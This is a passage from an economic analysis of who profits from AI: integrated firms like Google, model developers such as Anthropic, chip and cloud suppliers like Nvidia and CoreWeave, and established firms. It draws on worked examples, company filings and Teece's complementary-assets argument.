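A company that owns several layers can lose money on its models and still profit from AI. In the earlier example, a customer pays $100 for an AI service, and the application firm pays $40 of that to an AI developer. If competition halves the price of the model to $20, an independent developer that pays $20 for computing makes no gross profit, while the application firm's gross profit rises from $60 to $80. A company that owns both businesses still makes $80 in gross profit, because its application business gains the $20 that its model business loses.

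Google has businesses in all of these layers. It designs some of its own chips, rents out computing, develops the Gemini models and builds them into products such as search. Cheaper models would hurt Google much less than OpenAI, as long as customers kept paying the same for the finished product. If competition lowered that price too, Google would lose along with everyone else. Chatbots could also take advertising away from its search engine.

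The OECD expects firms in several layers to be able to keep their market power even as model prices fall. They can favour their own products, offer their best models only to selected customers, bundle AI with software that customers already use, and make it harder for customers to leave. A rival with an equally good model would still have to persuade people to change their email, documents and cloud storage.

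Like Amazon, Google earns money when its cloud customers choose Claude over its own models. Rijo reports that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. Suppose Google sells $100 worth of Claude and supplies all the computing it needs. At Anthropic's average rates, Google would receive a $16 fee and $58 for computing, or $74 in total, before paying for its data centres and electricity. As a shareholder, it would also own part of whatever Anthropic kept.

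### A simulation in which models earn a rent

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) shows what an economy might look like if AI models stayed very profitable while robots and AI gradually took over work from people. In the simulation, competition limits the owners of robots to an ordinary return, because anyone can build more robots. But the owners of AI models also collect a *rent*, a payment for their intellectual property above the cost of providing the service.

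In most of the runs, this rent is about an eighth of the economy's output. On US output of $30 trillion, that would be $3.75 trillion a year, more than five times the cash flow that OpenAI and Anthropic need in Peterson's main case. Rent that large would take far more automation than most economists expect by 2035, since it is two and a half times the extra output implied by the median economist's growth forecast.

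Wossnig assumes the size of the rent and warns that the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, so the simulation can't show whether AI developers will keep that much. Wossnig considers an eighth conservative, because AI could take over whole jobs and model owners could gain more power to raise prices. If the rent grows with automation, it reaches about a quarter of output, and nearly half in the extreme case. Both possibilities depend on competition staying weak, and people who expect users to keep most of the value doubt that it will.

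The simulation, built to compare taxes, also shows how much it matters who owns the AI models. In the simulation, when a country buys its AI from foreign firms, the rent goes abroad as a licence fee, and foreign owners gradually come to hold about 70% of the country's capital.

### How high prices drive customers away

Even a developer without rivals can't keep all the value it could create, because high fees can make adopting AI unprofitable. Peterson takes this point from the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton.

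Suppose there are 100 tasks, each of which costs $100 to do without AI or $20 in computing to do with it. To use AI, customers also have to reorganise their work, which costs between nothing and $80 per task, with the tasks spread evenly over that range. They switch a task to AI only if the price of the AI plus the cost of reorganising is below $100.

| Price of AI per task | Tasks that switch | Developer's profit | Customers' gain | Value created |
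|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 12 | $880 | $60 | $940 |
| $60 | 50 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| $45 | 69 | $1,720 | $1,890 | $3,610 |
| $30 | 88 | $880 | $3,060 | $3,940 |
| $20 | 100 | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

A developer without competitors would earn the most by charging $60 a task. It would keep two thirds of the value created, but customers would never switch half of the tasks. At $90 it would earn less than half as much. If customers could run their own system for $45 a task, the developer couldn't charge more than that, and its share of the value would fall to about 48%. If they could do so for $30, its share would be 22%.

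Developers could avoid some of this loss by charging customers different prices. Charging by results, as Friar has proposed, would let a developer charge a lot for valuable work without driving away customers who gain less. But the developer would have to know what the work was worth to each customer, and customers who felt overcharged would look for another supplier. Some developers might also choose not to charge the most profitable price. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit.

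Large customers have the most reason to build their own models. A company that pays $500 million a year to a developer with a gross margin of 80% is paying $400 million more than the developer spends to serve it. The company could spend up to that much a year on adapting a freely available model and still save money. It would need computing capacity, data and engineers, so most smaller firms could not do this. The robot maker Figure ended its partnership with OpenAI in 2025 to develop its own models, because it needed them to fit its robots closely and thought OpenAI's aims were too broad.

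Anthropic depends heavily on a few very large customers. Its five largest accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, while it had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time. But Anthropic also has many smaller customers. It says more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, over 12 times as many as a year earlier. For a customer that spends $100,000 a year, hiring even one engineer to replace Claude would probably cost more than it saved.

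## The view that suppliers of chips and computing capacity will profit most

Suppliers of chips and computing capacity get paid whichever AI developer wins, because every developer needs what they sell. They have also earned the largest profits from AI so far. People who expect this to last argue that computing capacity will stay scarce and that few companies will be able to supply it.

### Why suppliers might keep the most

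A model uses computing power every time someone asks it a question, so suppliers' sales grow with AI use whether people choose ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Nielsen, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026) at the Boston Consulting Group think the biggest winners so far are the companies that supply AI's physical infrastructure, including makers of memory and gas turbines, and landlords with access to scarce grid power. In *Who Will Win as AI Rewrites Competitive Advantage?*, they compare computing with electricity in the early twentieth century, when power companies began to take a share of every industry's output.

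Suppliers of AI computing also have few rivals. The OECD reports that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for GPUs, the main type of AI chip, and the three largest cloud companies had 74% of the cloud market. These figures are three years old, and the cloud figure covers all cloud services, not just AI. Carpinelli and colleagues give a figure of 65% for the same three companies, but it comes from a different research firm, so it doesn't prove that the companies' share has fallen.

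New suppliers also take years to enter the market. Carpinelli and colleagues note that a factory for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars, and that running it profitably takes know-how that is hard to copy. The OECD adds that switching chips is costly for customers, partly because of the software that goes with them.

Demand has risen quickly. The OECD's figures for the five largest American technology firms imply that their capital spending will rise by about two thirds in 2026, from $400 billion to $660 billion. In August, Nielsen and colleagues put the 2026 spending of the largest cloud companies at $750 billion, though the two estimates may not cover the same firms.

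### Nvidia's profits

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Its operating profit was $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue, after production costs of about 25% and other operating expenses of 8%. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for its third quarter was about $2.5 billion.

Most of Nvidia's profit must be economic profit. At its latest rate, the company makes about $310 billion a year before tax. For that to be an ordinary 10% return, Nvidia would need $3.1 trillion of capital, nearly five times what the five largest technology firms are forecast to invest in 2026.

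Nvidia's profit is also larger than the total that users spend on AI, which Exponential View put at $175 billion a year. That profit therefore depends on Nvidia's customers continuing to invest ahead of demand, which they will do only if users eventually pay much more for AI than they do now.

Nvidia expects slower growth in the current quarter. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the company forecasts revenue of $130 billion and a gross margin of 71–72%, down from 74.8%. Because the quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, revenue per week would rise by only about 4%, and gross profit per week would hardly change. The forecast assumes no sales of data centre computing to China. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) reports that the shares fell about 13% after the results and mentions an accounting investigation by the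 US Securities and Exchange Commission.

### What Anthropic pays its suppliers

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). A year earlier it spent $2.3 billion, twice its revenue. The suppliers' income from Anthropic nearly quadrupled, while their share of its revenue fell sharply. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that Anthropic had reserved capacity in advance at a cost that didn't rise with demand.

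The suppliers' share rose again in the third quarter, to 58%. Anthropic's computing cost about $9.9 billion in those three months, more than in the whole first half. Of that, $5 billion was for capacity booked at short notice, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). This is good evidence for the view that suppliers will profit most, because a developer that runs out of capacity has to pay whatever suppliers ask or turn customers away.

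Long-term contracts protect both sides from such swings. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. It pays only as the companies deliver. Zinner adds that Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. Kahn reports that Anthropic's own customers had outstanding contracts with it worth about $10.8 billion in June, which is 4% of what Anthropic must pay the three cloud companies.

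Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of this falls before the end of 2030. In the year to September 2027, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion, slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate. To keep these costs at 58% of revenue, it would need about $122 billion in revenue that year, 1.8 times the third-quarter rate.

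Anthropic could pay the first year's bill even if its sales stalled, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, as Nolan reports. Amodei has said that the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expects.

Suppliers aren't guaranteed the whole $900.9 billion. Anthropic's deals with SpaceXAI, which provides computing on Nvidia chips, are worth up to $120.5 billion, but according to Zinner, either company can cancel them with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

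### How gross profit divides among the layers

Tunguz (2026), in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, estimates that application firms, not suppliers, earn the largest share of gross profit. He traces payments from the power plant to the customer in November 2026, converting every price into dollars per year for each watt of computing equipment. A data centre landlord buys electricity for $0.80 and charges $1.98 for space and power. A cloud company that specialises in AI chips pays the $1.98 and charges $9. A firm that runs AI models pays the $9 and charges $15. An application firm pays the $15 and sells a finished product for $25.

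The application firm keeps $10 of the $25 as gross profit, or 40%. The cloud company keeps 28%, the firm that runs the models 24%, the landlord 5% and the power company 3%.

Tunguz assumes that application firms have a gross margin of 40%. Their share of the chain's total gross profit must then also be 40%, because all the gross profits add up to the final price. If their margin is below about 32%, the cloud company gets the largest share. Exponential View estimated that application firms kept only 8% of what customers spent in early 2026. With that margin, the cloud company's share in Tunguz's chain would be 43%.

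Tunguz also counts the cloud company's profit before depreciation, the yearly cost of its chips and other equipment wearing out or becoming obsolete. He takes the $9 from CoreWeave. In the third quarter, CoreWeave's depreciation and amortisation came to 52% of revenue, or about $4.65 of the $9. Subtracting that reduces the cloud company's gross profit from $7.02 to about $2.37. Most of the $4.65 pays for equipment, so it goes to chip and server makers, which Tunguz's estimate doesn't include as a separate layer. The table shows how the shares change.

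| Layer | Tunguz's estimate | After depreciation | Application margin of 20% | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Running AI models | 24% | 24% | 32% | 32% |
| Cloud company | 28% | 9% | 37% | 13% |
| Chip and server makers | not counted | 19% | not counted | 25% |
| Data centre landlord | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Power company | 3% | 3% | 4% | 4% |

The cloud company is second in the original estimate, first if only the application margin changes, and fourth after both changes. Chip and server makers rank second once they are included. Their 25% is revenue, not gross profit. If all the equipment came from Nvidia, about three quarters of that revenue would be Nvidia's gross profit, and the rest would go to the firms that make its chips and parts.

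The share for running AI models is probably too high for a company like Anthropic, because Tunguz calculates it for a firm that runs a model but doesn't pay to train one. He warns that the whole estimate has a meaningful margin of error, because it combines contract prices with his own modelling. He is also a venture capitalist at Theory Ventures, and venture capitalists profit when start-ups, many of which sell applications, look like good investments.

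### What happens when the shortage ends

Critics of the suppliers' case argue that high profits attract new capacity, which then drives prices down, as it did for shipping lines after they all ordered container ships. For every $100 of Nvidia's sales now, the products cost about $25 and operating expenses are about $8. If competition halved its prices and it sold the same number of chips, its gross margin would still be 50%, but its operating profit would fall from about $67 to $17.

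Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer. The new total is more than three years of production costs at the current rate, so Nvidia could be left with chips or factory capacity it didn't need if orders fell.

Suppliers reply that the shortage is getting worse. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November that the company was selling some capacity for more than $40 million per megawatt a year, and new four- and five-year contracts for $20–25 million. CoreWeave's average across all its equipment is about $9 million, or $9 per watt, the figure in Tunguz's estimate.

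If the cloud company in that estimate charged $20 and customers still paid $25 for the finished product, the cloud company's share of gross profit before depreciation would rise from 28% to 72%. Application firms and firms that run models would split $5 instead of $16. But the higher price is for new equipment, which produces more per watt, so customers would probably pay more than $25 for its output.

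The shortage hasn't benefited all suppliers equally. According to figures from the property firm CBRE, cited by Tunguz, asking rents for small data centre spaces in North America rose only about 4% in a year, to roughly $205 per kilowatt a month. The price of computing has risen much faster. For now, the extra money seems to be going mostly to companies that already have chips installed rather than to the owners of the buildings.

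Contracts can delay the effect of a price fall. Anthropic's minimum payments, for example, run into the 2030s. Nielsen and colleagues report that makers of gas turbines and grid equipment have orders stretching beyond 2029, so new power supplies will also take time. These delays give suppliers several profitable years, but the extreme prices Intrator described could disappear much sooner.

### Customers that design their own chips

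Nvidia's largest customers are also trying to depend on it less. The largest cloud companies provided $60.1 billion of its latest revenue, just over half. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, called TPUs and Trainium. According to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Anthropic spreads its work across TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's chips. Anthropic has also agreed to buy computing capacity based on Google's chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125–150 billion, according to Zinner.

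So far, this hasn't stopped Nvidia's growth. Its sales to the largest cloud companies rose by about 70% in a year, while its other data centre sales nearly tripled. Nvidia could still be losing market share, because the whole market is growing, and the OECD's 90% figure is too old to show whether it is.

If customers designed their own chips, profit would mostly move from one supplier to another. Broadcom helps Google design its chips, and manufacturers such as TSMC still have to make them. The suppliers as a group would earn less if Broadcom and TSMC couldn't charge as much as Nvidia does. Google would also keep some of the profit it now pays to Nvidia, which fits the view that firms spanning several layers will do best.

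AI developers could also bypass the cloud companies. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. In Tunguz's chain, a developer that did everything itself would pay about $6.60 for equipment, space and power instead of the cloud company's charge of $9, saving about a quarter before staff and financing costs.

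Anthropic rents most of the computing capacity it needs. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet. Other companies will own and have to pay for the buildings and equipment.

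### Who pays for the build-out

Cloud companies take much more risk than chip makers. Nvidia gets its money when it sells a chip, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the latest quarter. A cloud company that buys the chip has to earn back the price over several years, before newer chips make the old one uncompetitive.

CoreWeave's third-quarter results show what that costs.

| CoreWeave, third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Share of revenue |
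|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion | 100% |
| Adjusted profit before interest, tax and depreciation | $2.26 billion | 62% |
| Depreciation and amortisation | $1.89 billion | 52% |
| Operating profit | $0.21 billion | 6% |
| Net interest | $0.85 billion | 23% |
| Net loss | $0.71 billion | −19% |

CoreWeave looks very profitable before depreciation and interest. If its equipment lasted two thirds as long as its accounts assume, depreciation would rise by half and the company would have a large operating loss. Investors have become more worried about this. Shares in CoreWeave and two similar companies, Nebius and IREN, fell by more than 30% in October, according to a Reuters report cited by EconoTimes.

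Intrator's higher contract prices are the best counterargument. CoreWeave has $132.5 billion of contracted business yet to deliver, and its margin should improve if new contracts at more than twice its current average price replace old ones. Its costs for new chips and borrowing will also rise, so its margin will improve less than it would from the price increase alone.

The largest cloud companies have other profits to draw on, but they also need much more revenue. The five largest are forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026. If what they buy lasts five years on average and investors want a 10% return, the firms would need about $198 billion of gross profit in the first year to cover depreciation and that return. This is more than everyone currently spends on AI in a year, and it covers only the 2026 investment. Some of that investment is for other things, such as search and online shops,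 so AI doesn't have to earn the full amount.

Carpinelli and colleagues are more optimistic. They calculated in January that if prices and use stayed as high as they were then, new AI data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment in them had, and recoup that investment quickly. They also list short reinvestment cycles and uncertain demand as risks over the next several years.

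Suppliers have also started to finance their customers. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March and may provide up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought $5 billion and may add $15 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, according to Zinner. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and lends it money for the rent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

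These arrangements can be good business, but some of the money the suppliers receive from Anthropic is money they provided. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Broadcom could lose both its rent and its loan, while Google and Amazon could lose a major cloud customer just as their Anthropic shares lost value.

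## The view that established firms in other industries will profit most

Banks, hospitals, drug makers and other established firms buy AI from developers and hope to profit from using it. People who expect them to profit most think AI will become something any company can buy on similar terms. Profit would then go to the companies that have things AI doesn't provide, such as a banking licence, a sales force or patients' records.

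### Why inventors lose to the owners of other assets

The argument comes from the economist David Teece, who tried to explain in *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (1986) why firms that invent something often earn little from it while customers, imitators and other companies benefit. His main example in a revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, is the CT scanner, which makes cross-sectional images of the body.

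The British company EMI introduced its CT scanner in the United States in 1973. The scanner was much more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI couldn't provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had a reputation for good service, and they could copy the scanner's essential features. EMI had lost its lead by 1978. In October 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel prize for the invention. That year the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company, and General Electric later acquired the scanner business. Besides lacking a service network, EMI was hurt by new federal controls on hospital spending, which had shrunk the market.

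Teece's argument has four premises:

1. Rivals can copy the invention. Patents often give little protection, and secrecy works only if the product doesn't reveal how it was made.
2. The industry settles on one basic design, after which firms compete mainly on price.
3. Customers can't use the invention by itself. Someone has to manufacture it, sell it and service it.
4. Only a few firms own the assets needed for this, and a newcomer can't quickly build or rent them.

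If all four are true, the owners of the scarce assets can copy the invention or demand most of the profit from its supplier. The conclusion changes if any premise is false. An inventor whose work is hard to copy has time to build or buy the assets it lacks. An inventor that needs only general-purpose assets, such as a factory that can make any running shoe, can hire them and keep the profit.

Teece advised inventors in a weak position to get control of the scarce assets before their imitators did. Some AI developers seem to be doing this. For example, OpenAI has a stake in a company that owns accounting firms, and Anthropic has bought a biotechnology start-up.

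### Does AI fit the argument?

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025) apply Teece's framework to AI and expect the leading technology companies to profit most instead, because they will control the assets that matter and confine newcomers to applications.

They accept most of the first premise. Patents do little to protect AI models, and Google researchers published the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, in 2017. Developers can keep their methods secret, along with their models' *weights* (the numbers a model learns in training), but employees change jobs and secrets leak. In March 2023 someone put the weights of Meta's Llama model online about a week after Meta began accepting requests for access. By the end of that year, 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants, according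 to Azoulay and colleagues.

More recent figures suggest that copying has gone a long way but is incomplete. A report by Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, found that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the money spent on it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* Customers therefore pay about 12 times as much for the same amount of work from closed models. Some customers must think the leading models are still worth a lot more than the free ones.

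Azoulay and colleagues name six complementary assets: computing infrastructure, the ability to run models for many users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and the improvements that come from users' feedback. A company needs these to build and operate a leading model, but to profit from AI a hospital needs patients, doctors and permission to treat people. Technology companies could therefore beat other model builders and still earn less from AI than hospitals. The outcome depends on which assets are scarcer. Azoulay and colleagues say the decisive ones may not have emerged, because nobody yet knows what will hold back the use of AI across the economy.

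The insulin market supports the case for established firms. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate sales of synthetic insulin more than two decades after their patents on its formulation expired, because their brands and distribution kept them ahead.

### Bain's $4.7 trillion

The consulting firm Bain forecast in 2026 that AI would put $4.7 trillion of corporate profits "at stake" by 2035. This is presumably a yearly amount, because Bain compares it with a single year's profits and calls it about a fifth of the world total. It consists of $1.1 trillion from higher productivity, after customers have taken their share of the savings, $2.2 trillion from new products, and $1.3 trillion of existing profit that moves from some companies to others. Bain also divides the total among four groups of industries. (Both sets of figures add up to $4.6 trillion because of rounding.)

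| Group | Profits at stake | Examples | What Bain expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology foundation | $1.5 trillion | Chips, data centres, cloud computing, AI models | Very fast growth, because every other industry needs them |
| Rewired | $1.5 trillion | Drugs, health care, software, carmaking | A contest in which fast-moving firms can pull ahead |
| Augmentation | $1.3 trillion | Hotels | Similar businesses, with profit going to the best users of AI |
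| Revolution | $0.3 trillion | Customer support, IT services, tutoring | AI replaces much of what the firms sell |

About two thirds of the total is outside the technology group, but this supports the case for established firms less than it seems to. The $1.3 trillion that moves between companies adds nothing to overall profits, and some of it will go to start-ups and technology companies. If all of that movement happened outside the technology group, new profit there would be about $1.8 trillion, not much more than the $1.5 trillion for technology.

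Medical imaging is Bain's clearest example of established firms profiting from AI. It finds that the profit from AI that reads scans is going to hospitals and device makers, which already have the data, regulatory approvals and clinical procedures, rather than to AI start-ups. In customer support, by contrast, AI handles most routine questions at a fraction of the old cost, and Bain expects the profit to go to whoever owns the AI.

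Bain's technology estimate looks low compared with the valuations of AI developers. In Peterson's main case, OpenAI and Anthropic would need to generate about $700 billion a year of free cash flow by 2036 to justify their spring valuations. That is nearly half of what Bain assigns to chips, data centres, cloud computing and models together. At their November and December valuations, they would need about $1.1 trillion, or nearly three quarters of Bain's figure.

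The comparison is rough because profit and cash flow differ. A company still building data centres can report a large profit but have little cash left after paying for them. Bain also appears to count only changes since 2025, which would leave out the large profits Nvidia was already making. In Peterson's optimistic case, the two developers needed only about $290 billion at their spring valuations, which would fit easily within Bain's estimate. But someone who believes both Bain's forecast and Peterson's main case has to believe that the two developers will take most of the technology group's new profit.

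Bain doesn't explain in the brief how it calculated any of these amounts. It wrote the brief for chief executives, urges them to act before their competitors do, and earns money by advising companies like theirs. Its figures are therefore weak evidence of how much established firms will gain, but its distinction between new and redistributed profit is useful.

### Which industries could keep the gain

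Nielsen and colleagues, consultants at the Boston Consulting Group who also advise established firms, say five factors decide who gains in an industry. Three determine who gets the value: how much of the industry's work AI can do, how concentrated the market is, and how well firms can protect their data. The other two, how much computing the industry needs and the effect of regulation, determine how quickly value moves and how much of it leaves the industry.

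They expect shareholders to keep most of the gain in finance because a few large, regulated firms dominate the industry, at least until regulation protects those firms less. In retail, they expect competition to pass almost all of the gain to consumers within a few years. In health care, they expect consumers to gain, but drug companies' shareholders to benefit too because AI makes it cheaper to discover medicines.

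Nielsen and colleagues think that rivals will have about equally good AI within two to three years, because everyone can buy similar models. Lasting advantages would then come from assets that AI can't reproduce, such as physical equipment, trusted relationships, large networks and data that a business generates continuously. Visa, for example, uses its more than 257 billion transactions a year to improve fraud detection. Expertise and fixed collections of data, which many established firms depend on, look like much less secure advantages.

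A firm can also keep its customers but lose its profit, which Nielsen and colleagues call *hollowing*. In customer service, the AI companies Sierra and Decagon charge for each problem their systems solve, leaving established firms with the difficult cases that still need people. Investors already expect something similar in software, where established companies have lost about $2 trillion of market value.

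Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, sees the same threat to banks. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan’s Dimon Positions AI as Competitive Banking Battleground* reports that he expected his bank to win in 75 areas out of 100 and perhaps lose in 25, and that he described clever competitors "cherry picking very narrow parts of the ecosystem". Dimon has an obvious interest in sounding confident, but even he thinks the bank may lose in a quarter of the areas. If those are the most profitable ones, it could lose far more than a quarter of its profit.

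### When every rival has the same tools

Competition can pass all the gains from AI to customers, even when AI works very well. Suppose several insurers each sell a policy for $100 that costs them $90 to provide, including the normal return on their capital, and AI can cut that cost to $80.

| Situation | Price | Insurer's cost | Profit per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | $90 | $10 |
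| One insurer has AI, its rivals don't | $100 | $80 | $20 |
| Every insurer has AI, and prices fall by the full saving | $90 | $80 | $10 |
| An insurer without AI, after prices have fallen | $90 | $90 | $0 |

The first insurer to adopt AI doubles its profit, but only until the others adopt it too. Customers then save $10, and the insurers' profits return to their original level. An insurer that refuses to adopt AI makes no profit, so AI can be essential to a firm without increasing its profit. Bain can therefore be right that each company has a great deal of profit at stake, even if the industry's total profit doesn't rise.

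Competition usually leaves firms something. In a standard textbook model, identical firms choose how much to sell, no new ones can enter, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. If a technology then cuts everyone's costs equally, the firms' share of the gain is:

```
firms' share = 2 / (number of firms + 2)
```

Under the formula, a firm without competitors keeps two thirds of the gain. Two firms together keep half, four keep a third, and twenty keep about 9%. Real industries are more complicated, but the formula suggests that shareholders of several similar competing banks would keep most of the gain only if something else held prices up, such as customers who rarely change banks.

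Teece's fourth premise matters here because a licence that every bank has keeps out newcomers but gives no bank an advantage over the others. To keep a saving that its rivals can also make, a firm needs an asset they lack or rivals that compete only weakly.

### When computing gets cheaper

Cheaper computing can lower the profits of companies that buy AI, even though one would expect it to help them. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one AI developer that sells to two competing firms. Its example is Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both used OpenAI's models to build assistants for lawyers.

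First, the developer sets one price for using the model and another for *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on a firm's own data. Each firm then chooses how much data to use. More data makes its product better, but the firm has to prepare the data and pay for the fine-tuning. Finally, the firms set their prices. The demand for firm i's product, when its competitor is firm j, is:

```
dᵢ = 1 − pᵢ − θₚ(pᵢ − pⱼ) + qᵢ + θ_q(qᵢ − qⱼ)
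```

Here p is a product's price and q is its quality. The two θ terms measure how readily customers switch to a product that is cheaper or better.

When the computing needed for fine-tuning gets cheaper, consumer surplus and the developer's profit always rise. The two firms' profits fall if computing is initially expensive, and rise only once its cost drops below a certain level.

The table shows the model's results for invented inputs. Customers respond twice as strongly to differences in quality as to differences in price (θ_q is 2 and θₚ is 1), the AI model adds no quality before fine-tuning, and preparing data costs 1.5 times the square of the amount used. Results are relative to a starting value of 100.

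| Computing cost of fine-tuning | Each firm's profit | Developer's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 92 | 116 | 135 |
| 0 | 98 | 129 | 166 |

As the cost falls from 6 to 1, each firm uses about 2.6 times as much data to try to make the better product. Both products improve equally, so neither firm takes customers from the other, but both pay for the improvement. The developer sells more of its service to each firm. Even when fine-tuning takes no computing at all, the firms earn slightly less than they did at the start.

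In this model, competition over quality always hurts the two firms and helps the developer. But stronger price competition can raise the firms' profits, because the developer may respond by charging them less.

The developer in the model has no competitors, which probably makes its position look too strong. Qian and colleagues also leave out the computing cost of answering users' questions, a large expense for real developers. The two firms are identical, so neither has the kind of scarce asset that Teece had in mind. A law publisher with records that nobody else could obtain would do better than either.

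### Have the profits of firms that use AI risen?

There is little sign so far that using AI has made established firms more profitable. According to Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different*, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the company Larridin found no significant link between public signs that a company was adopting AI and changes in its operating margin.

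They did find that companies which described their AI projects in detail had faster revenue growth. Faster growth can raise profit even if the margin stays the same. A company with a 15% margin whose sales rise from $100 million to $110 million makes $16.5 million instead of $15 million. But fast-growing companies may have more projects to describe, so the link doesn't prove AI caused the growth.

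The finding on margins suggests that early adopters are not yet taking profit from slower rivals, since if they were, their margins should have risen relative to everyone else's. Instead, AI may have saved them little so far, or the savings may have gone to customers, employees and AI suppliers.

Surveys of executives support the first explanation. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 80% of firms had so far seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity. One likely reason is that executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, according to another version of the paper.

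American executives are more positive. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 of them and found gains in output per worker that varied by industry. A later summary, *AI, Productivity, and Work*, adds that the measured gains are smaller than executives perceive and come more from new products and higher demand than from lower costs. Most of these firms rent AI from outside suppliers. Their rivals can rent it too, so the technology alone is unlikely to give any of them a lasting advantage.

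Surveys with direct questions about profit give widely different results. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center cites a 2025 MIT paper in which 95% of companies that had invested in generative AI got no return, and a November 2025 McKinsey survey in which 39% of companies said AI had raised their operating earnings. The McKinsey figure covers all kinds of AI, including older systems that companies have had years to learn to use. Babina (2026) argues in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that such differences are to be expected because some data measure the invention of AI and others its use, and some record what firms do and others what investors believe.

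Data on company behaviour are also mixed. According to MarketScale, an MIT-led study of S&P 500 companies found no consistent link between adopting AI and revenue per employee. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) used payment records from 21,559 American firms and found that the heaviest spenders on AI increased their workforce by about 10% after adopting it, while light spenders saw no significant change. Two of the three researchers work for Ramp, which supplied the payment records. A growing workforce suggests that a business is doing well, but it is weak evidence of higher profit, and successful firms can also afford to spend more on AI.

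Even the gains that executives expect would be hard to see in company accounts. The firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey forecast that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. A company that spends $30 of every $100 of revenue on labour would save about 40 cents if it produced the same output with 1.4% higher productivity. If it kept all of that, a 15% profit margin would rise to 15.4%, before the cost of the AI.

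## Whether a lead in AI lasts

Forecasters disagree about whether users, AI developers, suppliers or established firms will profit most from AI, mainly because they disagree about how long one developer's model can stay better than the rest. If rivals catch up within months and customers switch freely, the price of using a model falls towards the cost of computing. Users and established firms then get good models cheaply, while chip makers keep selling to every developer that is trying to catch up. AI developers can make large profits only if their lead lasts, or if something keeps customers from switching after it ends.

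Customers who are slow to leave can make up for a short lead. In an invented example, a developer spends $6 billion training a model that earns $1 billion of gross profit a month while it is the best on the market. Once a rival matches it, competition removes the profit on every customer willing to leave, but the other customers keep paying the old price for one more year.

| Length of the lead | No customers stay | A quarter stay | Half stay |
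|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −$3 billion | $0 | $3 billion |
| 6 months | $0 | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| 12 months | $6 billion | $9 billion | $12 billion |

With a three-month lead, the developer loses money unless at least a quarter of its customers stay. Researchers have measured fairly well how long leads last, but they know much less about how many customers stay.

### Prices and turnover

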